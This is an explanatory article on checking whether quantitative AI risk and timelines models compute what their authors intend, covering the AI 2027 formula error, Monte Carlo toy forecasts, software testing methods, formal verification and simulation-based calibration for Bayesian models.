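# Checking that quantitative AI risk models compute what their authors intend

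## What it means for a risk model to compute what was intended

Quantitative models of AI risk turn assumptions about AI into a number, such as the year in which some capability arrives or the probability of a catastrophe. Most are short programs, spreadsheets or statistical fits, and most readers see only the final number. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published such a model with its scenario *AI 2027*. The model estimates when an AI system will be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. Because of an error in one formula, the code had AI speeding up research 3.06-fold halfway through a typical run, when its author meant 1.87-fold. The group wrote in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that correcting the formula moves the median arrival date about nine months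 later.

People could find that mistake without waiting to see whether the forecast came true. They only had to check whether the program computed what its author intended, which is a narrower question. A program can pass that check and still be badly wrong about AI. But if it fails, its output does not follow from the assumptions its author defended, so the arguments for those assumptions don't support the output. Even short programs can contain such mistakes. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, whose critique led to the correction, puts the whole model at about 300 lines.

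### Verification and validation

Simulation engineers distinguish verification from validation. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, first distinguishes the conceptual model, which is the mathematical or logical representation of the thing under study, from the computerized model, which is that representation running on a computer. Verification means checking that the program implements the conceptual model correctly. Validation means showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended use, within the range of conditions it covers. Validity therefore depends on purpose. For example, a forecast could be good enough to show that an early arrival is possible but far too coarse to choose between 2028 and 2030. British government analysts use nearly the same definitions. In the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), verification means checking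 that an analysis is free of errors and satisfies its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its purpose.

*Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (National Research Council, 2012) divides verification into code verification, which checks whether the program implements the intended algorithm, and solution verification, which determines how accurately that algorithm solves the equations for the quantity of interest. For a forecast built on random draws, solution verification largely means checking that the program makes enough draws. When the AI Futures Project reran its model, the results differed slightly from the published ones because of sampling error alone. Before attributing a shifted median to a bug, a reviewer needs to know how much the median varies between runs that differ only in their random draws.

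For AI forecasts, validation is harder than verification. Sargent points out that nobody can validate a theory of a system that does not yet exist, because there is nothing to run experiments on, and that we usually cannot be very confident in a model of a system without observations of it. Both limits apply to models of superhuman AI and AI catastrophes. Verification needs only the program and a clear account of what its author intended, and both can be available when the model is published.

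### Time horizons and a toy forecast

Several of the risk models in later sections use a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an AI model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter because they require a higher success rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, notes that a horizon is not the time an AI agent can work unattended. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on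 tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than on the mostly software tasks of the original paper.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that regularity invites extrapolation. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks. It stands at 4 hours today, and the forecaster expects it to double every six months. The calculation is

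months until arrival = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

The ratio is 32, which is five doublings, so the answer is 30 months. This invented forecast is far simpler than anything in the literature, but it is close in form to the core of the AI 2027 model, and the definitions that follow use it as an example.

### Models that carry guesses forward and models that fit data

A sensible forecaster would be unsure of the six-month doubling time. A forward Monte Carlo model represents this uncertainty by drawing parameters at random from distributions its author has stated and computing an outcome from each draw. Suppose the forecaster gives the doubling time a median of six months, so that the true value is equally likely to be longer or shorter, and an 80% interval of four to nine months, with a 10% chance that it is below four and a 10% chance that it is above nine. The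 program draws thousands of doubling times, multiplies each by five and sorts the results. The median is 30 months and the 80% interval runs from 20 to 45. Data affect such a model only through the judgement of the person who chose the distributions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists Monte Carlo simulation and structured questioning of experts among the main quantitative techniques for AI risk, and notes that the field lacks historical data.

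Other models estimate their parameters from data. Examples include METR's time horizons and the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's performance to its size and the amount of its training data. Suppose an AI system attempts ten tasks of similar length and completes seven. The likelihood of a candidate success rate is the probability of getting exactly those data if that rate were the true one. It is about 27% for a rate of 70% and about 12% for a rate of 50%. Maximum-likelihood fitting means choosing the value with the highest likelihood, which is 70% here.

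A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter before the data are seen. If the analyst thought the rate had to be either 50% or 70%, with both equally likely, the prior is one half for each. Weighting the prior by the likelihoods gives the posterior, the distribution after the data are seen, which is about 69% for the higher rate and 31% for the lower.

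The bootstrap gives an interval without a prior. The analyst draws ten results at random from the ten observed, putting each one back before drawing the next, recomputes the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. In this case the 10th and 90th percentiles of the recomputed rates are 50% and 90%, which gives an 80% interval. A bootstrap interval covers only the kind of variation that the analyst resampled. *The Customer Is the Builder*, for example, fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons, extends it to tasks as long as a working year, and resamples the AI models 10,000 times to put a band around the crossing dates. The paper warns that the band reflects variation across the selected models and leaves out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. The band would also leave out a coding error, because all 10,000 refits would run the same faulty code.

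### Implementation, specification and input errors

Sargent cautions that an error found while checking a program may come from the data, the conceptual model or the program itself. Any of the three can make the toy forecast wrong.

An implementation error is a place where the code, spreadsheet or fitting routine does something other than what its author meant. For example, the ordinary log function in Python and R takes the natural logarithm, but the forecast needs the logarithm to base 2. A forecaster who forgets this gets 3.47 doublings instead of 5, and a median of 21 months instead of 30. The result changes even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI have not, and the forecaster will agree that the line is wrong once someone points it out.

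A specification error can remain even when the code is correct. Suppose the forecaster believes that each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, but writes the equation with a constant doubling time because it is simpler. The program returns 30 months, as the equation implies, but the forecaster's beliefs imply about 37. An equation can also match its author's beliefs exactly and still describe the world wrongly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human working time. They found that difficulty barely changes for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and is close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast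 that treats all doublings alike cannot reflect this difference.

An input error is a wrong or outdated value in a correctly built model. If the 4 hours came from an old table and the best system is now at 8 hours, only four doublings remain and the median should be 24 months. Checking the source of the value is enough to find the error.

These categories are easy to tell apart here because the example states what its author believed. Published models often have only a few paragraphs of prose, which can leave the author's intent unclear. For example, the toy forecast's write-up might say "we assume that horizons keep doubling roughly every six months, perhaps slowing somewhat", while the code holds the doubling time constant. This is an implementation error if the author meant to program the slowdown and forgot, but a specification choice, perhaps a poor one, if the author decided the slowdown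 was too small to include. Similarly, if the 4 hours turns out to be a 50% horizon in a forecast whose target is an 80% horizon, one reader will call it a wrong input and another a missing conversion in the equations.

The AI Futures Project ran into this difficulty. A footnote to the *Response to titotal's critique* says the original write-ups were "not precise enough" to demonstrate what Eli Lifland, who was responsible for the formula, had intended. The best evidence is indirect but decent. The original code stored each speed-up as its excess over one, which would have been an odd choice for someone who meant to average the speed-ups themselves. The intended formula also makes more sense than the published one, which produced speed-ups below one when run into the past. Still, an author who has to reconstruct an intention after seeing the results has some freedom in deciding what counts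 as a bug. The AQuA Book has analysts record the method, inputs and planned checks in a design document, so that an independent reviewer can verify the analysis against it. For a model of 300 lines, a page of equations and one worked example would serve the same purpose.

### Why wrong answers survive

In most programming, someone eventually compares a wrong answer with the right one and finds the error. If a payroll program overpays people, the accounts department will notice within the month. But nobody can check a forecast of superhuman AI in 2029 against the outcome until 2029, and it may never be possible to check an estimate of the probability of extinction.

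Intermediate measurements are of limited help because they can be imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A program that had predicted 6 hours and one that had predicted 60 would both have been consistent with this measurement. The interval was wide because the test suite had few very long tasks and the best models were close to solving all of it. The problem persisted into November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

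Wide forecast intervals also make errors harder to notice. With the wrong logarithm, the toy model returns 21 months, which lies inside the correct 80% interval of 20 to 45 months, so nobody looking only at the output would have reason to object. Matching past data doesn't guarantee that a model computes what was intended, either. In one version of the AI 2027 model, the faulty formula made the simulated curve match the earliest measurements better than the intended formula did.

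Authors can miss errors in a model because they stop checking once its results look plausible. In 2013 an undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, tried to replicate a paper on voting that the statistician Andrew Gelman had co-authored five years earlier, and found that one variable had the wrong sign. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) reports Gelman's explanation that the results "seemed perfectly reasonable" and that he would have gone back to search the code if they had looked ridiculous. It also describes a study of three molecular-biology laboratories, where researchers blamed the way the experiment had been run in 88% of the cases where results went against their expectations, and gave little or no scrutiny to results that agreed with them. Forecasters who debug in this way will remove the errors that push a date away from what they expect and keep many of those that push it closer. These errors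 would not cancel out across a group of forecasters who expect similar dates.

It is hard to say how strongly this affects AI forecasting, and the AI 2027 case is not a clean example. With Lifland's parameters, the faulty model gave a median of August 2027, while his overall judgement at the time was 2030. He attributed the gap mostly to factors the model left out, which was reasonable but meant that the gap did not lead him to the bug.

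Physicists have a partial remedy in blind analysis, in which the computer hides the true result until everyone has agreed on the method. Nuzzo recounts that Saul Perlmutter's supernova team worked on data that the computer had shifted by an amount unknown to them. Perlmutter explained in PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research* that this makes researchers look for mistakes even when the answer would not have surprised them. A forecaster could easily do the same by having the program add a secret number of months to every date it displays until the debugging is over.

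## Tests for simulations that carry expert guesses forward

Most AI timelines models are forward Monte Carlo models. They have no posterior, so tests built for Bayesian fits, such as parameter recovery, don't apply to them. Testers also usually lack an oracle, the software engineering term for a way to tell whether a given output is right.

For decades, scientists have had to test software without knowing the correct output. Kanewala and Bieman (2018) reviewed 62 studies in *Testing Scientific Software* and found that scientists often write programs because nobody knows the answer yet. They also found that scientists tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, so they run the code to judge the model and rarely to look for faults in the code. Some scientists thought they had to revise their physics, then discovered that a small programming fault had caused the trouble. A forecaster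 who responds to a surprising median by adjusting the input distributions could make the same mistake.

Still, a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for a cosine, which has to lie between −1 and 1. Python Health Data Science's *Verification and validation*, a practical guide to simulation, recommends adding checks that stop the program with an error if something doesn't look right. A forecasting program could stop whenever it draws a negative doubling time or computes a probability above 1. These checks take almost no effort to add, but they miss any wrong result that is still possible, which is what a bug in a forecast usually produces.

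### A forecast with a misread interval

Suppose the forecaster from the earlier toy example now wants to know when the 50% time horizon will reach 4,096 hours, or about two working years. Starting from 4 hours, that takes ten doublings. The forecaster is also less sure of the pace than before, and gives the doubling time a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a normal, bell-shaped curve) with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

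The program has to convert the interval into the middle and the spread of that curve. The median doubling time is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(2.5 × 9) = 4.74 months. On a normal curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so

log standard deviation = ln(9 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (2 × 1.28) = 0.50.

Ten doublings then take a median of 47 months. They finish within 36 months only if the horizon's doubling time is less than 3.6 months, which has a probability of 29%.

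Suppose the programmer types 1.96 where 1.28 belongs, an easy mistake because 1.96 is the figure for a 95% interval and the one most people remember from a statistics course. The log standard deviation falls to 0.33. The median stays at 47 months because it depends only on the two ends of the interval, so checking the median won't reveal the error. But the chance of arrival within 36 months falls to 20%, and anyone using the model to decide how hard to prepare for an early arrival will understate that chance by almost a third.

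The table shows how the correct and the faulty program behave under each kind of test.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer: chance of arrival within 36 months | 29% | 20% | Yes |
| Exact answer: share of doubling times below 2.5 months | 10% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Limiting case: no doublings needed | 0 months | 0 months | No |
| Unit check: all inputs in years | 29%, unchanged | 20%, unchanged | No |
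| Metamorphic: twenty doublings instead of ten | Median doubles | Median doubles | No |
| Metamorphic: same interval, relabelled as 95% | Falls from 29% to 20% | Stays at 20% | Yes |
| Backcast: median horizon two years ago | 7 minutes | 7 minutes | No |
| Plot of 100 trajectories: number outside the interval | About 20 | About 5 | If someone counts |
| Reimplementation from the write-up | 29% | 20% | If the write-up gives the 80% |
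| Sensitivity: lower end 2 months instead of 2.5 | Rises from 29% to 39% | Rises from 20% to 33% | No |

### Exact answers and limiting cases

An exact-answer test runs the program on a problem that someone can solve without it. Sargent lists this as a standard technique, in which modelers compare simple cases of a simulation with the known results of analytic models. The toy forecast has an exact answer throughout, because ten times a lognormal quantity is also lognormal, and the 29% comes from a table of the normal distribution.

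Published timelines models are rarely this simple. Many include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and there may be no formula for the result. A tester can then switch off parts of the model until the rest can be solved. For example, if the speed-up is fixed at one and the doubling time is constant, the model should return the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. But this doesn't test the feedback loop, which is the most complicated part of the code.

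The expected answer also has to come from outside the program. If the tester computes it with the program's own function for converting intervals, both figures will be 20% and the test will pass even if the function is wrong. It is safer to count draws, because a tenth of the doubling times should fall below 2.5 months and a tenth above 9 months, whatever distribution the author chose. The tester doesn't need to know anything about lognormals to check this. I expect few other tests to find as many errors with so little work.

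Limiting cases are exact-answer tests at the edge of the input range, where the answer is usually obvious. Sargent's example is a factory simulation with nothing in process, which should usually show no output. Python Health Data Science mentions running an idle system. In the toy forecast, a target equal to the present horizon should give an arrival time of zero, and an interval that runs from 4.74 to 4.74 months should put every run at 47.4 months. These tests would catch a loop that always adds one step before it checks the target. However, a limiting case that removes the uncertainty cannot reveal mistakes in how the program handles uncertainty. The tests therefore miss the misread interval, because an interval of zero width gives a spread of zero whether the program divides by 2.56 or by 3.92.

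### How much of a difference is chance

A tester who compares a simulated probability with an exact answer can calculate how far chance alone could move it. Each run either arrives within 36 months or doesn't. If the true probability is p and the N runs are independent, the simulated share has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N).

With p = 0.29 and N = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.45 percentage points. The gap between 29% and 20% is then about twenty standard errors, far too large to be chance. With 100 runs, the standard error would be 4.5 percentage points and the gap about two standard errors, which a tester could reasonably attribute to chance.

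More runs would not correct the faulty program's result. A million runs would cut the standard error to 0.05 points, but the program would still report 19.9%. More runs do help the tester detect smaller errors, because quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error.

The standard error also helps testers set a tolerance, which Kanewala and Bieman list among the difficulties of testing numerical programs. If a tester checks fifty outputs and rejects any that are more than two standard errors off, a correct program will fail two or three checks. A limit of four standard errors would almost never reject a correct program, and with 10,000 runs it would still catch an error of two percentage points or more. The standard error of a median needs a different formula, which gives about 0.3 months for the toy forecast at 10,000 runs.

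### Unit checks and metamorphic tests

A unit check follows the units through a calculation. A number of doublings has no unit, so multiplying it by a doubling time in months gives months, and the program should take logarithms only of ratios. A tester can run the check by converting every input in months to years, which should leave every probability unchanged. If the doubling times are converted but the deadline stays at 36 instead of becoming 3, the program will show arrival as almost certain, which exposes the missing conversion. Using monthly growth rates in a loop that steps by year causes similar errors.

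A coverage level such as 80% has no units, so this check misses the misread interval. But forecasters could borrow the idea by storing the coverage level with the interval, as in "2.5 to 9, 80%", and making the sampling function reject any interval without one. The programmer would then no longer have to remember which constant to type.

The conversion to years is a simple case of a metamorphic test, which compares two or more runs whose outputs must be related in a known way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose outputs cannot readily be checked for correctness. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, a result that is hard to confirm when the network is large. If travel is possible in both directions, however, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from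 C to A. The shortest distances from A to any point on the path and from that point to C must also add up to the total. Chen and colleagues planted an error in such a program and showed that the return trip and the two partial trips together reveal it.

*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function over several inputs and their outputs. The property has to be necessary because, if it only usually held, a violation could come from the model itself rather than from a fault in the code.

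The toy forecast has several such relations. Twice as many doublings must take twice as long. Widening the interval around the same median must raise the chance of arrival within 36 months, because 36 months is below the median and a wider distribution has more probability in its lower tail. The faulty program satisfies both relations, and would satisfy any other that holds for every lognormal distribution, because it is a correct program for a forecaster who meant a 95% interval.

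A relation can catch the error only if it involves the coverage level. If the tester keeps the ends at 2.5 and 9 months but relabels the interval from 80% to 95%, the distribution should become narrower and the chance of early arrival should fall from 29% to 20%. If the program has 1.96 written into it, the output will stay the same. This test works only if the program accepts the coverage level as an input. Chen and colleagues recommend designing follow-up tests around the errors that programmers usually make in that type of program. The example supports them, because the generic relations miss the bug that a relation aimed at a common mistake finds.

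Random output complicates the comparison, since two runs of a correct program will differ anyway. Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, describe statistical metamorphic testing, in which the tester runs the program many times for each input and applies a statistical test to the two sets of outputs. The main obstacle is computing time. Their example is Covasim, an epidemic model that several countries used for COVID-19 policy, which has 64 input parameters and can take hours for a serious run. Covasim's tests exercise 88% of its code, but many have no automatic way of recognising a wrong result. Two of its vaccine tests, for example, only plot the results for a person to inspect. To avoid running the model so many times, Clark and colleagues apply causal inference to existing runs to estimate the effect of changing an input.

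Most AI timelines models can be tested more simply. A simple model runs in seconds, and a tester can often remove the randomness from the comparison by starting both runs from the same random seed, so that they use the same draws. Doubling the number of doublings must then double every arrival time in the toy forecast, and even a tiny discrepancy reveals a fault.

### Backcasts and single trajectories

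A backcast runs the model into the past and compares the result with what happened. In the toy forecast, a horizon of 4 hours today and a doubling time of 4.74 months imply a horizon of about 7 minutes two years ago. If evaluators measured 7 minutes at the time, the model's median passes the test. If they measured 2 hours, either the code or the assumption of steady doubling is wrong, and the backcast alone is not enough to tell which, because it checks the code (verification) and the assumption (validation) together.

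Backcasts are good at exposing formulas that give sensible results over the range the author had in mind but absurd ones outside it. For example, the faulty formula in the AI 2027 timelines model gave research speed-ups below one in the past. But a single history contains little information about spread. For the horizon two years ago, the correct toy program gives an 80% interval of about 19 seconds to 38 minutes and the faulty one gives about 1 to 24 minutes, so most measurements that would fit one would also fit the other.

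A good match to past data is also weak evidence if the author used the same data to choose the inputs. In Sargent's version of the test, the modeler avoids this by building the model on part of the historical data and testing it on the rest. AI forecasters have only a few years of measurements to divide, so their backcasts will often be partly circular.

Plotting individual runs exposes faults that a summary hides. Forecasters usually publish a median with a shaded band, and the band can look smooth even if no single run does. Sargent recommends graphs of the model's behaviour over time and traces, which follow one entity through the model to check its logic. In the toy forecast, each run should be a straight line on a logarithmic axis, starting at 4 hours and reaching 4,096 hours after ten doublings. A kink, a jump or a wrong starting point would be visible immediately. The tester can also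 recalculate one run by hand to check that, for example, a run with a doubling time of 4 months reaches 4,096 hours at 40 months.

The misread interval is harder to see, because all its lines are straight and start in the right place. The tester can reveal it by also drawing the lines for 2.5 and 9 months. A correct program should put about 20 of 100 trajectories outside these two lines, while the faulty program puts only about 5 there. With 20 trajectories, the expected counts are 4 and 1, and a correct program will produce 0 or 1 about 7% of the time.

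### Independent reimplementation

A second programmer can rewrite the model's code from the written description alone and compare the results. Sargent recommends doing this for at least the critical components. In the toy case, the second programmer reads "lognormal, 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months", gets 29%, and asks why the published figure is 20%. The method doesn't require an exact answer or a known relation to check against, so it works on models too complicated for the other tests. I think it is the best check for a published forecast whose code is a few hundred lines long.

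Having a second programmer write the simulation from the write-up also tests the write-up. If it gives only "2.5 to 9 months", the second programmer must guess the range's coverage level. A guess of 90% would give 24%, which matches neither program. The disagreement then shows that the write-up is incomplete, which readers of a forecast should know even if the code is right.

A disagreement between the two programs does not show which one is wrong. Kanewala and Bieman cite Hatton and colleagues, who compared several software systems written for geoscientists and found that they produced reasonable but essentially different results. The programs can also agree on a wrong result if both programmers misread the same ambiguous sentence, or call the same library function without noticing that it expects a 95% interval. A second program built faithfully from the description will reproduce any specification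 error in it.

### Sensitivity analysis as a search for bugs

Forecasters usually vary their inputs to learn which assumptions matter most. This can also reveal bugs if the tester writes down the expected direction and rough size of each change in the output before running the model. An input may have no effect because the code never uses it, or an effect in the wrong direction because of a sign error. Sargent notes that experts usually know which direction an output should move, and often roughly how much, even for systems that nobody can observe. Exploring the output this way is the main means of judging models of those systems.

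A correct model can produce results its author didn't expect. Raising the upper end of the toy interval from 9 to 12 months moves the median arrival from 47 to 55 months, although the forecaster may have wanted only to lengthen the slow tail. The code is correct here. A lognormal distribution has only two free parameters, so its median must move when one end of the interval does. An odd response to one input in Davidson's model of AI takeoff speeds likewise raises the question of whether the code is wrong or the result is correct but unexpected.

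Sensitivity analysis won't reveal that the interval was misread unless the tester varies the coverage level. Lowering the interval's bottom end to 2 months raises the chance of early arrival by 10 percentage points in one program and about 13 in the other. Few people would know what increase to expect precisely enough to call either figure wrong.

### The limit of proof

All these tests try only some of the possible inputs. In formal verification, someone writes a specification in a precise mathematical language, and a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the code meets it for every input the specification covers. Until recently, this took far too much work for a forecasting script. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines that took years of expert work to verify.

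AI made such proofs much easier to produce in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that language models suit this work because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the language model has to try again. Proving properties of a 300-line timelines model now looks realistic.

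EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proofs address whether programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. The faulty toy forecast could meet all of these conditions, because it runs without trouble and returns 20%.

Suppose a specification describes the calculation itself, requiring that 2.5% of the doubling times fall below the lower end of the interval and 2.5% above the upper end. The program with 1.96 meets this specification, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it. The program with 1.28, which does what the forecaster wanted, will fail. The proof only compares the code with the specification, so it can't show that the specification itself is wrong.

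This happens in practice. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, describe an AI system that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise was impossible and the false conclusion became provable. They also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its formal statements of graduate-level mathematics to compile, though only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

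Verified programs show a similar gap. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and ran it on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a proof tied to a property defined in the specification. The researchers note that the method's prompt didn't ask for such properties, and that a proof without that tie may still establish something useful. Their other result is more relevant to forecasts. In their own system, which required the tie, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests of the intended behaviour.

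Formal verification could still help forecasters, partly because it forces someone to write the specification. As Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, verification requires a property to verify. For the toy forecast, the specification must state what share of the doubling times should fall below 2.5 months. The forecaster can answer "a tenth" without reading any code. An AI system can then write the program and the proof, but if it also guesses that share from "2.5 to 9 months", the forecaster still has to check the guess.

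## Simulation-based calibration for Bayesian models

The tests described so far suit programs that calculate outputs from estimated inputs. A program that fits a Bayesian model to data also has to compute a posterior, and it can get this wrong even when the prior and the data model are sensible. For most models worth fitting, nobody knows the exact posterior, so a tester has nothing to compare the program's answer with. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) avoids this problem by fitting the model to simulated datasets. The tester knows which parameter values produced each dataset and can check where they fall within the resulting posterior.

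### Why the ranks are uniform

Write p(θ) for the prior over a parameter θ and p(y | θ) for the probability of data y given θ. Suppose a tester draws a value θ* from the prior and then simulates data y from it. There are two ways to write the probability of this pair:

p(θ*) × p(y | θ*) = p(y) × p(θ* | y).

The left side follows the order in which the tester produced the pair. On the right side, the data come first, and θ* is then drawn from the posterior. The two sides are equal, so for any given data, θ* has the same distribution as a draw from the correct posterior.

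Suppose the fitting program returns L independent draws from the posterior it has computed. If the program is correct, θ* and these draws all come from the same distribution, so θ* is equally likely to occupy any place when the L + 1 values are sorted. The rank of θ*, which is the number of draws below it, therefore takes each value from 0 to L with probability 1 ÷ (L + 1). With 99 draws, each of the 100 possible ranks should turn up in 1% of simulations. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* for any Bayesian model and any single number computed from the parameters.

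### Running the test

The procedure follows directly from the derivation:

1. Draw θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from θ*.
3. Fit the model to that dataset and take L posterior draws.
4. Count the draws below θ*.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 N times and plot the N ranks as a histogram, with a separate histogram for each parameter.

Most of the computing time goes to the N fits, although they can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets with 100 posterior draws each in most of their examples, but they note that even a few simulations will catch gross errors. When simulations are scarce, they suggest merging neighbouring ranks until each histogram bar holds about 20 simulations. The bars will be uneven even if the program is correct, so they also draw a band that should contain 99% of a correct program's bars.

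Most Bayesian software produces draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw starts from the one before. Neighbouring draws are therefore similar, and too many of them can land on the same side of θ*, which creates spikes at both ends of the histogram. To correct this, the tester thins the chain, for example by keeping every tenth draw if 4,000 draws carry as much information as 400 independent ones.

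The shape of the histogram helps to diagnose the fault. If the posteriors are too narrow, θ* lies above or below nearly all the draws too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, θ* lands near the middle too often, and the histogram has a hump. If they sit too low, θ* is above too many draws and the bars rise to the right; if they sit too high, the bars fall. These patterns are easy to mix up. *Voxel-wise Bayesian Estimation for Multi-Population Positronium Lifetime Imaging* (2026), a medical imaging paper that recommends SBC, interprets ranks concentrated away from the tails as a sign of overconfidence, but they indicate posteriors that are too wide.

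Small errors may not show up in the histogram. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximate method on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulations. All the bars stayed inside the band, but a plot of the cumulative share of ranks showed slightly too many low ranks.

### A standard deviation in place of a variance

Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and a single observation y equals θ plus noise with variance 1. The prior and the observation are equally informative, so the correct posterior is N(y/2, 1/2), with a standard deviation of 0.71. The second number in this notation is a variance, but the usual random-number functions in Python and R expect a standard deviation. A programmer who copies the 1/2 into the code gets posteriors that are centred correctly but too narrow.

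The program's 80% interval then extends 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 on either side of y/2, when it should extend 0.91. The true value's distance from y/2 has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the faulty interval extends only 0.91 standard deviations each way and contains the true value about 64% of the time.

With 1,000 simulations and 99 posterior draws in each, the expected histogram looks like this:

| Rank of the true value | Correct program | Faulty program | Faulty program, one block per 10 simulations |
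|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 100 | 181 | ██████████████████ |
| 10–19 | 100 | 94 | █████████ |
| 20–29 | 100 | 80 | ████████ |
| 30–39 | 100 | 74 | ███████ |
| 40–49 | 100 | 71 | ███████ |
| 50–59 | 100 | 71 | ███████ |
| 60–69 | 100 | 74 | ███████ |
| 70–79 | 100 | 80 | ████████ |
| 80–89 | 100 | 94 | █████████ |
| 90–99 | 100 | 181 | ██████████████████ |

If the program were correct, 99% of the bars would fall between about 76 and 125. The two end bars are far above that range, so the error is visible even without knowing the correct posterior. A plot of the posterior means would look correct, because the error affects only the posterior's width.

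Talts and colleagues use this same model to argue that one simulated dataset is not enough to check a program. For a true value of 0 and an observation of 2.1, they give the posterior standard deviation as 0.5, which is actually the variance. They conclude that the true value lies more than two standard deviations from the posterior mean, so a correct program would seem to have failed. With the right standard deviation, the distance is about 1.5 standard deviations. Their argument still holds, since any single dataset can be unusual by chance, but the slip shows that even specialists in checking Bayesian software can confuse variance with standard deviation.

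### From Geweke's test to ranks

Checking a Bayesian program against its own prior is older than SBC. Geweke (2004), in *Getting it right*, tested programs that draw from posteriors and used the tests to find and correct errors in two published articles. His method builds a single long chain that alternates between drawing parameters given the data and drawing new data given the parameters. If the program is correct, the parameters in this chain follow the prior, so their averages should match the prior's.

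With a lot of data, Geweke's chain moves slowly because the parameters and the data tightly constrain each other, so the test takes a long time to give a clear answer. Princeton LIPS's *Testing MCMC code, part 2* adds that a failure doesn't show where the bug is, and recommends running the test only after all tests of the individual parts have passed.

Comparing averages can also miss serious errors. Suppose a sign error in the normal example centres the posterior on −y/2. The average of these posteriors over all simulated datasets still equals the prior exactly, because positive and negative observations are equally common. But the 80% intervals would contain the true value less than half the time, and the rank histogram would be strongly U-shaped.

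*Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (Cook, Gelman and Rubin, 2006) compares each true value with the posterior from its own dataset. Cook, Gelman and Rubin computed the share of the posterior below the true value, which should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across datasets. They converted these shares to normal scores and tested them statistically.

The theory holds for an exact posterior, but programs return a finite number of draws. With 99 draws, the true value lies below or above all of them in 2% of simulations, even if the program is correct. The estimated share is then exactly 0 or 1, and its normal score is infinite. Correlated draws cause a further problem, which Gelman acknowledged in a correction published in 2017.

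The 2018 paper's team ran into these problems when they tried to use the method. One of them recalled in *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018) that they kept getting bad results even on models they knew worked. Talts and colleagues showed this with a linear regression in Stan, a widely used program that fits such Bayesian models very accurately. The 2006 procedure indicated serious faults, while a histogram of ranks from thinned draws was flat. Counting ranks solved the first problem because a rank of 0 or 99 is treated like any other.

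### Programs that ignore the data

For several years, many statisticians believed that SBC could not be made to detect a program that ignores the data. Suppose the program in the normal example never reads y and returns draws from the prior, N(0, 1). The true value also comes from N(0, 1), so its ranks are uniform and the program passes the test. Its 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time, but they are useless because they are the same for every dataset.

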